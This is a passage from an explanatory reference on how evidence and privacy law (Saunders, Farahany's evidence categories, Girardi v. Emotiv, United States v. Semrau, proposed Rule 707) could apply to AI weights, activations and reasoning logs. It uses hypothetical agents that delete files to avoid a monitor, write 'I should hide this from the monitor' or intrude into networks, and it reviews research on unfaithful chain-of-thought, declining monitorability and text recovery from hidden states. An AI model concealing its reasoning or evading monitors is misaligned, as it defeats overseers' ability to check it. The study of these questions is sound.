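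*Saunders* matters in practice to AI developers because it separates regulation from prosecution. The court accepted that applying full trial guarantees to preparatory inquiries would hamper regulators. A regulator could therefore require a manager to explain why she released an agent, but a prosecutor who later used her answer to convict her would face the objection that succeeded in *Saunders*. That objection would not apply to the agent's logs, because they existed before anyone questioned her. A passphrase only she remembers would raise the problem Martens described.

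### Farahany's four kinds of evidence

The law professor Nita Farahany (2012), in *Incriminating Thoughts*, argued that the division between physical and testimonial evidence is too crude, and that brain evidence exposes its faults. A P300 recording is physical in form, since it is a pattern of voltages, but investigators want it for what it reveals about a memory. She proposed a spectrum of four categories:

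- Identifying evidence comes from characteristics that distinguish one person from another. A brain example would be a scan whose pattern of folds matches an earlier scan of the same person.
- Automatic evidence arises without conscious processing, such as a change in brain activity caused by alcohol.
- Memorialized evidence is stored information. Farahany puts photographs, papers and memories in this category, so it would include a suspect's memory of a victim's face.
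- Uttered evidence is a response, whether spoken aloud or silently. If a suspect thinks "yes" when an officer asks a question and a machine detects it, that would be an utterance.

Her later essay, CAFE's *The Thumb the Thought and the Fifth*, applies the spectrum to the phone cases *Payne* and *Brown*. She observes that the judges relied on terms such as "cognitive exertion" and "mental processes", and seemed to be looking for distinctions that the older division could not provide. This fairly describes the disagreement over thumbprints.

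The categories overlap, however. The P300 is an automatic response, but it is evidence of a stored memory, and the spectrum alone does not determine which aspect should count. Grouping memories with papers is also risky. Under *Fisher*, the contents of voluntarily written papers have no protection, so a court that treated memories the same way would reach the opposite result from *Selvi*, even though people do not choose to form memories.

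*Incriminating Thoughts* justifies the privilege as an excuse for silence, since the suspect would otherwise have to lie, face punishment for contempt of court, or incriminate himself. This creates a further difficulty, because a person whose brain the state reads directly never faces that choice. The theory therefore gives him little ground for objecting to what many people would regard as the worst intrusion.

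Two years earlier, in *The Right to Silence Protects Mental Control*, Fox (2010) had used this gap to argue instead that the right to silence protects control over one's own mental life. He used this theory to explain why people commonly feel that the police may not extract thoughts from a suspect's head against his will. His theory fits *Selvi* better, but it has trouble explaining why courts can compel witnesses in civil cases to reveal what they know, an objection to mental-privacy theories that Balakrishnan also records.

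Shen (2013) raised a more practical criticism, warning that talk of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Minority Report* can detach legal argument from what brain imaging can do.

### The four categories applied to AI

Farahany's categories describe evidence from people, and the application to AI systems below is this reference's own. No court has adopted it.

| Category | Counterpart in an AI system | What an authority could learn |
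|---|---|---|
| Identifying | A hash of the weights | Whether two files are the same model |
| Automatic | Activations | What the model computed on one input |
| Memorialized | Training content stored in the weights | Which texts or personal details the model can reproduce |
| Uttered | Chain-of-thought | What the model wrote on the way to its answer |

The identifying category is the most useful. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one number in the file will almost certainly change the string. Suppose a regulator records the hash of the bank's loan model in March, without learning anything about the model's contents, and receives the weights in October. If the hashes match, the regulator knows that it has the same file. A developer would struggle to object to such a demand on grounds of secrecy. However, the hash does not prove that the bank used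 this file when it refused the applicant. The hash also changes if the developer converts the weights to another number format, even when the model behaves almost identically.

The memorialized category also helps because it draws attention to people outside the company. If a model has memorized a customer's address, the customer has a privacy interest in it that the developer might not bother to defend. But an examiner cannot search the weights directly for an address. She usually has to prompt the model and see whether it reproduces the text, so the stored content reaches her as an output.

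The distinction between automatic and uttered evidence fails more seriously for AI models. For a person, it depends on whether conscious processing took place. A model's chain-of-thought comes from the same kind of computation as its activations, and the law has no accepted way of deciding whether any of it is conscious. A stored chain-of-thought raises another problem because it is also a document and could count as memorialized evidence.

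The weights belong in more than one row. Their hash identifies the model, their contents include memorised text, and an examiner who has them can produce new activations and new chains-of-thought. An order for the weights could therefore give an authority access to all four kinds of evidence.

The categories are also a poor guide to how strongly a developer will object. On Farahany's account of the privilege, a person's claim is strongest for utterances, because only a demand for utterances could force them to choose between lying and confessing. A developer objects most strongly to giving up the weights, for commercial reasons that don't depend on how closely the material resembles speech.

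### Which purposes apply to a model

It is more useful to ask what the privilege against self-incrimination is for. Balakrishnan quotes the list of purposes that Justice Goldberg gave in *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), a US Supreme Court decision. Four of them matter most for AI.

The first purpose Goldberg gave for the privilege was to spare witnesses the "cruel trilemma of self-accusation, perjury or contempt". A witness who must answer under oath can confess, commit a crime by lying, or refuse and go to jail. Nobody can prosecute a model or punish it for contempt. The company can be prosecuted but has no privilege, so this purpose supports protecting the engineer's testimony but not the activations.

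Mental privacy is harder to dismiss because it depends on what has a mind. Balakrishnan cites the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Kristin Mace, who theorize that the privilege protects the results of cognition, which they define partly as comparing an inner world of knowledge with outside stimuli. This definition was meant to sort the mental processes of people who already had rights. It does not show that anything else performing the same function has those rights, even if one could argue that a language model performs it whenever it answers a question.

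Users' privacy matters, but a court can protect it by removing names from the logs or limiting who reads them. These measures would be a poor remedy for the subject of a forced brain test, because the examiner has already intruded on his mental privacy by the time anyone edits the report.

The privilege also discourages abuse. The English judge James Fitzjames Stephen, whom the Indian court quoted in 1961, recorded the remark that it is easier to sit in the shade "rubbing red pepper" into a suspect's eyes than to go out and look for evidence. Inspecting a model hurts no suspect, but the concern about lazy investigation still applies, because an authority that can demand every log may prefer to search a company's entire output for something suspicious instead of forming a case first. Limiting the scope of the demand would address this without giving the company a right to refuse altogether.

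Avoiding unreliable confessions is the purpose that applies best to models. According to Balakrishnan, some subjects of narcoanalysis become extremely suggestible, and investigators under pressure may frame questions that prompt incriminating replies. A language model can also produce a false explanation in response to a leading question. If an examiner asks in October why an agent deleted a file in July, the model may have no record of it and may write a plausible motive. The log from July does not have this defect, because nobody was questioning the agent about the deletion when it wrote the log, but an examiner would still need to check whether the log is faithful.

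The rule that *Selvi* adopted for volunteers would suit a model's explanations of its own actions. An examiner could use the model's answer as a lead but not as proof. If the model writes that it deleted a file to avoid a monitor, she can look for the deletion in the server records and check whether the model had read about the monitor beforehand. The worry about suggestibility applies to models and is enough to justify the rule, although the Indian court's stated reason, the subject's lack of conscious control, does not carry over.

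Developers can also produce misleading evidence in their own favour. In a 1987 polygraph case that Balakrishnan discusses, the Canadian Supreme Court quoted a warning that defendants could take the test many times and show the court only the result they liked. A developer can do this far more easily, by running a model a thousand times and disclosing only the ten runs in which it behaved well. An authority that accepts new runs as evidence should therefore conduct them itself or require the developer to record every run.

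## Girardi v. Emotiv: brain-data privacy law and what it could lend to AI

Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator, bought a headset made by the San Francisco company Emotiv, accepted its terms and chose to record his brain activity. His lawsuit concerned what a company may do with brain data that a customer has already given it, whereas *Selvi* limited the state's power to extract information from a suspect's brain. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, 2024) calls this the world's first judgment on data obtained with neurotechnology, meaning devices that monitor or alter the nervous system.

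### The headset and the order to delete

Girardi's headset, called Insight, arrived in March 2022. The judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) describes it as a band of sensors that collects data on the wearer's movements, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity. Girardi had to open an account in Emotiv's cloud, which stored his recordings. He could not get a copy because he had chosen the free licence, and only paying customers could export their recordings. He also complained that Emotiv kept users' brain data for research after they closed their accounts.

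Emotiv answered that Girardi had expressly consented and had never asked to withdraw his consent, and that the dangers he listed, such as hacking and resale, were hypothetical. It also said that it anonymised the research data, so the data counted as statistics and fell outside Chile's data-protection law.

The court relied on a 2021 amendment to the Chilean constitution, which requires legislation to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. Girardi had campaigned for that amendment as a senator. The court also rejected Emotiv's argument about statistics, because Chilean law requires specific consent for scientific research on people, and a customer does not give it by accepting a device's terms. The court held that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to privacy and to physical and psychological integrity.

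The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court found a violation because the headset was sold without all the necessary authorisations and without an assessment by the health authority. The health authority had said that the device needed no authorisation, though a customs certificate was missing. Girardi had asked the court to halt sales until Emotiv changed its privacy policy. The court instead told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset, and it did not define brain data. A bill that would define brain data and limit its use remains stalled, according to *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*.

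### What American states count as neural data

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that treat neural data unfairly or deceptively, but only case by case, as *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (Antonopoulos) notes. Several states have therefore added neural data to the sensitive categories in their own privacy laws. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four of these laws, and *From Maple to Mind Taps* (Cooley, 2026) covers Vermont's. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves connecting them to the rest of the body.

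| Law | Measurements covered | Inferences from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Central or peripheral, but only for identifying people | No express rule |
| California, 2024 | Central or peripheral | Excluded |
| Montana, 2025 | Central or peripheral | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Central only | No express rule |
| Vermont, 2026 (in force 2028) | Central only | No express rule |
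| Delaware, 2026 (in force 2027) | Neural data | Included if used to reveal a sensitive category |

A company might learn that a customer is anxious by measuring her brain waves with a headset, and most of these states would count that data as neural. If it instead inferred her anxiety from her breathing, perspiration and way of speaking, California and Montana would exclude the result from their definitions of neural data.

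Other details narrow the laws further. Victory doubts that Colorado's law covers many consumer products, since companies don't currently use neural data to identify people. California applies its stricter rules only when a business uses the data to infer something about the consumer. Montana, possibly by accident, placed its provisions in a genetic-privacy law whose main duties apply to companies that handle genetic data.

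Delaware's law goes furthest on inferences. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) lists national origin, citizenship and pregnancy among the new sensitive categories. An inference that reveals one of them is sensitive whatever data it came from. Consumers can also ask to see inferences about themselves, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. A California law signed in September 2026 similarly restricts workplace AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

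In 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that encourages countries to reform their own laws but contains no enforceable prohibitions. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) points out that the recommendation emphasizes informed consent, which may mean little because people may not understand or control what a device infers about their mental states.

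These laws mostly regulate companies and do little to block official demands. The California and Colorado privacy acts let businesses comply with subpoenas and government investigations. The Montana Legislature's stricter *SB 163* (2025) requires a government body that wants search results from a consumer neurotechnology database to get the consumer's waiver, or a warrant or investigative subpoena that a court has issued on probable cause. Officials may use lawfully obtained results in criminal investigations and in court. *Selvi* barred the state from forcing a brain test on anyone, but Montana lets the state obtain an existing recording if a judge agrees.

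### The case against special rules for brains

The Chilean amendment came out of a campaign for "neurorights", proposed human rights that would protect the brain and mind from neurotechnology. Critics argue that the campaign singles out the wrong data. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, considers protection for neural data necessary but far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. Victory makes a similar argument and warns that special rules encourage exaggerated beliefs about mind-reading devices. Browsing history may indicate someone's thoughts as well as a measurement of their nerves does.

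A definition broad enough to cover everything the nervous system does could turn every keystroke into sensitive data, because typing involves nerve signals from the brain to the hands. Victory concludes that lawmakers should focus on the uses and outcomes that worry them.

Supporters reply that brain data differs because people cannot choose what to reveal. The Montana Legislature adopted this view in its findings, which describe collecting such data as involuntary disclosure even when the user has consented to a narrow use. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist who helped draft the Chilean clause, called some of the criticism "poorly informed" (Spichak, 2025, *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*).

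The supporters are right that there is a difference, but it is one of degree. Someone who writes to a chatbot chooses her words but has little control over what a model infers from them about her health or politics. For AI, the critics have the better argument, because nearly all the information a language model has about its users comes from ordinary text.

### Why none of these laws covers a model

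These statutes do not cover a model's activations, even if the model is called a neural network. Montana defines neural activity as the activity of neurons or glial cells in the nervous system, and a model has neither type of cell. The statutes also protect only people. Montana defines a consumer as an individual who lives in the state. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), a separate declaration with no means of enforcement, recognises a right to mental privacy for "each individual". Chile's clause concerns the use of science and technology on persons.

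A lawmaker or judge could still borrow some of the methods in these laws without pretending a model is a person. One is to treat a raw signal separately from the conclusions drawn from it. A headset records voltages, and *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* examines the inferences needed to get from such recordings to a claim about a mental state. A reading of a model's activations depends on similar inferences. An order granting access to activations should therefore specify which readings the recipient may produce and require a record of how they were produced, so that the other side can challenge each step.

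The separation also matters for the loan applicant, because under a law like Delaware's, the probe's "foreign-born" score could itself be sensitive data even if the recorded activations were not, since it reveals national origin. An auditor checking for discrimination would then have to create the kind of information the law restricts. Delaware's exemptions for banking might cover this audit, but the same problem could arise with a landlord or an employer. Lawmakers who copy the rule on inferences should explicitly exempt supervised bias tests.

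Limits on purpose would transfer more easily. Vermont requires consent for neural data and also requires each use to be reasonably necessary for the purpose of collection. In Cooley's example, a company that collects brain data for a focus-training app could not rely on the customer's original consent to sell advertising insights from it. A regulator who obtains a company's AI agent logs to investigate an intrusion could similarly be restricted from using them to build a case against that company's customers. Cooley also notes that a company might get around the limit by stating very broad purposes at the start. Officials could do the same, so an order should name the incident and the questions it is meant to answer.

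Retention limits address the possibility that analysts will later be able to read more from the same data. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, raised this worry about brain recordings in Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025). It applies to activations too, since a probe built in 2030 could extract facts nobody had asked about from a 2026 recording. Many of the state bills described in Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) require companies to delete neural data once they no longer need it.

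Deletion is harder to arrange when the data is evidence. Emotiv could erase Girardi's recordings at once, but a company accused on the basis of an activation reading needs the underlying activations so that its own expert can check the reading. The deadline for deletion should therefore run from the end of the case, including appeals. Deleting activations also achieves little if the recipient can recreate them from the log and the weights.

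### Users' words inside the activations

When a developer records a model's internal states during real conversations, users' privacy is directly at stake. The reasoning log may quote the user in plain text, and litigants already seek chat logs in cases such as The New York Times v. OpenAI. Researchers have shown that activations can also reveal what the user wrote, even though they are just long lists of numbers.

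Much of this research concerns hidden states, the activations that a model passes from one layer to the next for each token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on a mathematical result that different texts never produce the same sequence of hidden states in a model's last layer. The hidden states therefore contain the same information as the text, and a sufficiently powerful algorithm could in principle recover every word. The paper's method needs the model's weights and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. An examiner with white-box access would normally have both.

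Recovery also works on long texts. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), researchers recovered prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from internal states, about twice the length of the loan application file. They tested their attacks on medical dialogues and coding requests. Some attacks did not require white-box access. The researchers also tried a defence based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individual details. The attack still recovered text with a very similar meaning, even when the defence made the model's answers significantly worse.

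A single hidden state can be enough to recover the gist of a prompt. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model whose weights are public. Each of its hidden states is 2,048 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The researchers ran the model on prompts to collect 2.68 million pairs of prompts and hidden states, then trained a second model to turn a hidden state back into a prompt, one token at a time. The method is meant to recover the prompt's meaning, which may be all that a snooping employer or insurer needs.

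A developer therefore cannot make activations anonymous just by removing the user's name. Emotiv similarly claimed that its research data was anonymous, and Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues objected that the company had not explained how its treatment of the data would prevent re-identification.

This affects how a court should protect the loan applicant. If the bank blacks out her income in the log but hands over the activations from the original run, a recipient who also has the weights may be able to recover the figure. Replacing her income in the text and then running the model on the edited version would be safer. The new activations would differ slightly from those behind her refusal, so the examiner would have to check that the model still refused her for what appear to be the same reasons. If the original activations are needed, the examiner could work on the developer's computers and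 take away only the readings.

When an agent breaks into a victim's network, the same issue arises for the people named in any files it opens. Even if the agent had no conversation with a user, the contents of those files passed through the model and left traces in its activations. The people named never dealt with the developer and probably don't know that the developer has their information.

### Could the model claim privacy for itself?

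Some writers argue that AI systems should have rights of their own. A post from the Center for Reducing Suffering sets out two main arguments. The first is that an AI system may deserve protection for its own sake if things can go well or badly for it in ways that matter to it. The second, a practical one, is that limited rights could be justified even if the system's moral status remains unclear.

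Neither argument leads directly to a right to mental privacy. The first requires showing that inspection harms the model, but an examiner can study a recording of activations without changing the model. The second requires explaining what people gain when investigators cannot see those activations.

A privacy right for a model could also block the research needed to find out whether the model deserves that right. Tech Policy Press' *Machines cannot feel or think but humans can and ought to* reports that Anthropic's AI welfare lead suggested researchers might use interpretability techniques to study whether a model has feelings. That research requires access to the activations, which the right would close off. The article objects to this line of inquiry on the ground that it draws attention away from human rights.

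Another objection is that legal personhood for AI would obscure human responsibility. The developer, often the party under investigation, would probably have to speak for the model and could then withhold its own logs by claiming the model's privacy. The Supreme Court rejected a similar tactic in *Braswell*, where a custodian tried to use his personal privilege to keep a company's records from a grand jury.

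## United States v. Semrau: how reliable a reading from inside a mind or a model must be

Privacy law and the privilege against self-incrimination help determine who may obtain a recording from inside a mind or a model. The rules of evidence then determine whether a court will hear what the recording supposedly means. The leading American case on that question is United States v. Semrau. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist charged with health-care fraud, had his brain scanned voluntarily, and the prosecution wanted to keep the results from the jury.

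In *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), Judge Jane Stranch wrote for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose area includes Tennessee, that the trial court had acted within its discretion when it excluded the brain scans. Semrau's companies sent psychiatrists to nursing homes and billed Medicare for their visits. The psychiatrists circled one billing code on their log sheets, and at Semrau's direction the staff billed a better-paid one. In Mississippi, the switch came twenty days after Medicare cut the rate for the circled code from $37 to $23. The new code paid $45. Semrau said he had found the codes confusing and tried in good faith to follow the rules. The case therefore depended on what he had believed six years earlier, which is the kind of fact a lie detector is meant to reveal.

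### Three scans and two answers

Semrau's lawyer turned to Steven Laken, whose company, Cephos, sold lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is working harder. In Laken's studies, volunteers "stole" a ring or a watch and then answered questions about it in the scanner. They were usually promised a small payment if their lie went undetected. Laken and his colleagues used the scans to identify the brain regions that deception activated most consistently.

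Laken and the lawyer wrote the questions about the charges, such as whether Semrau had billed a code "to cheat or defraud Medicare". Laken added twenty neutral questions, such as "Is today Tuesday?", to provide a baseline, and twenty others that mostly filled time. On 30 December 2009 Semrau lay in the scanner while a display flashed the questions in random order. Each question about the charges appeared with an instruction to lie or tell the truth. Each scan took about sixteen minutes. Nobody had told the prosecutors about the scans, so they could not watch or suggest questions.

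Laken found Semrau "not deceptive" on the first scan, which was about the billing codes, but "being deceptive" on the second, which was about billing separately for tests of involuntary movements. Semrau had complained that he was very tired, so Laken shortened the questions and scanned him again thirteen days later, in the evening. The result was "not deceptive", and Laken considered it more valid than the failed scan.

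Laken conceded under cross-examination that the scans showed only whether Semrau was truthful overall, so Semrau could have lied on some of the most important questions. Laken couldn't say how many lies someone could tell and still pass. He also conceded that the scans showed what Semrau believed when he was scanned, not what he had believed when he sent the bills.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

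Laken reported that laboratory studies had found accuracy between 86 and 97 per cent, though one of his own, which used a mock act of sabotage, found only 71 per cent. A single accuracy figure does not show how often a test catches liars and how often it clears honest people. *More on Semrau* (2012), a commentary posted on a blog about forensic science and law, welcomed the court's recognition that two numbers are needed to describe a test's errors. Laken testified to a "huge false positive problem". By his account, the technique misidentifies honest people as liars 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and in one 2009 study it cleared only 6 per cent of them.

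Suppose a test catches every liar but clears only 6 per cent of honest people. Given 100 liars and 100 honest people, it flags all the liars and 94 of the honest people. Someone who fails therefore has a 52 per cent chance of being a liar, barely up from 50 per cent before the test. A pass is much stronger evidence, because the six people who pass are all honest. Laken's report described a finding like the third scan as 100 per cent accurate, but a pass is that convincing only if no liar ever passes. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified at the hearing, said that Laken's error rates rested on "almost no data".

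Repeating the test makes a liar more likely to pass at least once. If the scans were independent, a liar with a 10 per cent chance of passing any one scan would have a 52 per cent chance of passing at least one of seven. Stranch was troubled that Laken's explanation for the failed scan could justify testing anyone until they passed.

### Rules 702 and 403

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, and the opinion must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Judges had often left doubts about these requirements for the jury to weigh. A 2023 amendment wrote the standard of proof into the rule for that reason, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The party offering the expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets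 each requirement.

To judge reliability, courts use four factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993):

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific field generally accepts it

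The factors are a guide, and a technique does not have to satisfy all four. Laken's technique did reasonably well on testing and publication, although much of the research was his own. It failed on error rates because nobody had measured them outside the laboratory. His volunteers were between 18 and 50 and had a little money at stake, whereas Semrau was 63, had maintained his account for years and faced prison. None of the studies had used a third scan to settle a disagreement between two others. The lack of real-world research also counted against the technique on standards and general acceptance.

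The court also doubted that anyone could measure the lie test's real-world error rate. Researchers can do that only if they already know who is lying, and only Semrau knew whether he was lying.

The court had independent grounds to exclude the test under Rule 403, which lets a judge keep out relevant evidence that is much more likely to mislead or confuse than to help. Semrau risked nothing by taking the test in secret, since his lawyer could have withheld a bad result. Lie-test evidence offered only to support a witness's credibility may lead jurors to stop judging that credibility for themselves. And a finding that Semrau was generally truthful was little use to a jury that had to decide dozens of separate charges. The jury convicted him on three counts and acquitted him on the others it considered, and Stranch thought this verdict was fully compatible with Laken's result.

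After *Semrau*, another judge with better studies could still admit brain scans, because an appeals court overturns a ruling to admit or exclude evidence only if the trial judge abused their broad discretion. State courts may also apply a different test. According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a Maryland judge excluded an fMRI lie test from a murder trial a month before the *Semrau* decision, under the older *Frye* standard, which depends only on whether scientists generally accept the method.

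### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which leaves a gap when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert. A clerk who prints the program's answer may know nothing about how the program works. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version reproduced in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if a human witness would have to meet them to offer the same conclusion. It would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments.

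The judiciary took public comments on the proposed rule from August 2025 to February 2026. Furman reports that most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few argued there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared the rule would encourage this. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

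Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The advisory committee declined to advance it in May 2026, and in June the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

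The revised draft is still useful as a checklist. It covers the products of artificial intelligence, normally requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence reliably, and requires notice to the other side. Under the accompanying note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce the output. They should also ask whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system, which litigants already dispute when the software is secret. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the proponent has not shown the result to be reliable, though validation studies with a low error rate can make up for the missing explanation.

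How draft Rule 707 would apply to internal states depends on what a party wants to prove. An analyst who testifies about a probe is an expert, so Rule 702 already governs her testimony. Rule 707 would apply if a developer's monitoring system flagged an agent automatically and a records clerk, rather than an expert, brought the printout. A reasoning log is harder to classify. A prosecutor could offer the line "I should hide this from the monitor" simply as a record of what the agent wrote, since it is not the sort of thing an expert would testify to. The loan model's statement that the applicant's postcode has a high default rate resembles an expert's conclusion if someone offers it to prove that the rate is high.

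### How often a reasoning log leaves out the cause

Unlike Laken, researchers who study models can plant the cause of an answer and then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they inserted hints into multiple-choice questions from two standard collections. A hint might be a user's remark that favours one answer, or attached data that gives an answer away.

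Suppose a model picks B when asked a question and C when the same question includes a hint pointing to C. The hint very probably changed its answer. When researchers checked such cases, the chain-of-thought acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The chains-of-thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a chain-of-thought discloses what influenced the answer.

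Those models are now old. In March 2026 Young published results for 12 models with downloadable weights, using the same six categories of hint on 498 questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5 per cent of the time, and hints that invited them to agree with the user 53.9 per cent of the time.

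A court would have to treat even these figures with care, because the error rate depends substantially on how one decides whether a log "acknowledges" a hint. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that invited agreement with the user, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

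Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. That gap is a good argument for giving investigators the log. The loan applicant's letter corresponds to the final answer, and it is much more likely than the reasoning to omit her postcode.

A model's disclosure rate determines how much an investigator can infer when its log does not mention a factor. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the applicant's foreign birth influenced the refusal, and then finds that the log does not mention it. Assume the model never mentions an influence that was absent. If it discloses real influences 25 per cent of the time, the omission lowers her estimate only to 43 per cent. If it discloses them 90 per cent of the time, her estimate falls to 9 per cent.

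A log that does mention a reason can also mislead. Davies and Bearman describe three ways a chain-of-thought can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to produce the text to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each failure needs a different kind of test. Tests that use hints are suited to detecting invented justifications, so a good score on them doesn't rule out the other two failures.

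The newest models may be getting harder to check. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", meaning that misconduct had become harder to detect by reading what the model writes. GPT-6 Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic reported slightly more such control in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it described the reasoning as still legible and informative. In internal audits, Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, although less of it in the more powerful ones.

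The developers mostly measured these things themselves, using different tests and definitions, and none of the three has reported a full set of faithfulness tests. A court looking for "standards controlling the technique's operation" would find none that the whole industry shares. It should also reject a rate measured on one model as evidence about another. The rates for the two DeepSeek models differed so much that even the same company's previous release is a poor guide to its next one.

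### How tools turn activations into a claim

An activation reading involves more steps than a log, and each can introduce errors. A probe is the simplest tool. Take the 8,192 numbers that one layer of the loan model computes for one token. The probe multiplies each by a weight that it learned from labelled examples, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

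score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 2.2 gives the 0.9 for "foreign-born" on the applicant's file. The analyst can measure the probe's accuracy by testing it on labelled applications she kept out of its training. But that accuracy rate holds only for applications like the ones she labelled. If most of the foreign-born applicants in her examples also lived in the same few postcodes, the probe may have learned to detect postcodes.

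A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns thousands of patterns, called features, without anyone choosing the question in advance. It rebuilds each set of activations by adding together a few of these features. Usually a person or another language model then labels each feature, for example as "immigration", after reading the texts on which it is most active. The rebuilt activations leave out some of what was in the originals, and a label may fit the strongest examples but not the applicant's file, where the feature was only slightly active. Such labels have no agreed error rate.

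An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. An investigator could ask it what information about the applicant was present in the loan model's activations. This is the most convenient of the three tools and probably the hardest to check. The oracle can give a plausible guess based only slightly on the activations, and its answer comes without a score showing how uncertain it is. Researchers can test an oracle on questions whose answers they know, but success on those does not establish an error rate for open-ended questions about a real incident.

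Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor its own models. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this work was proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a developer will not rely mainly on such readings to protect itself, both the developer and its opponents would have trouble persuading a judge to rely on them alone.

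A tool can be quite accurate and still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose a probe for concealment catches 95 per cent of real cases and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of innocent steps. An agent takes a million steps, of which a thousand involve concealment. The probe flags 950 real cases and 9,990 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. The probe would still help an investigator by narrowing her search from a million steps to about eleven thousand, but a prosecutor could not use a single flag as proof of concealment.

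Even a correct reading may not answer the legal question. The loan model may register that the applicant was born abroad without using that fact in its decision, just as a clerk could notice it on the form without acting on it. To show that the model used it, an examiner has to intervene, for example by altering the relevant activations and checking whether the model still refuses the loan. Changing the birthplace on the form is often easier and requires only black-box access.

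### Audit reports that cite the wrong evidence

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested what happens when an auditor can cite internal evidence. A small language model acting as auditor wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, identifying obligations and citing evidence. For some reports, it received only notes on the text. For others, it received readings from inside a second model that had processed the passage, including sparse-autoencoder labels, with or without the notes. In a control version, the readings came from a different passage, and the auditor was not told. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5.

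| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

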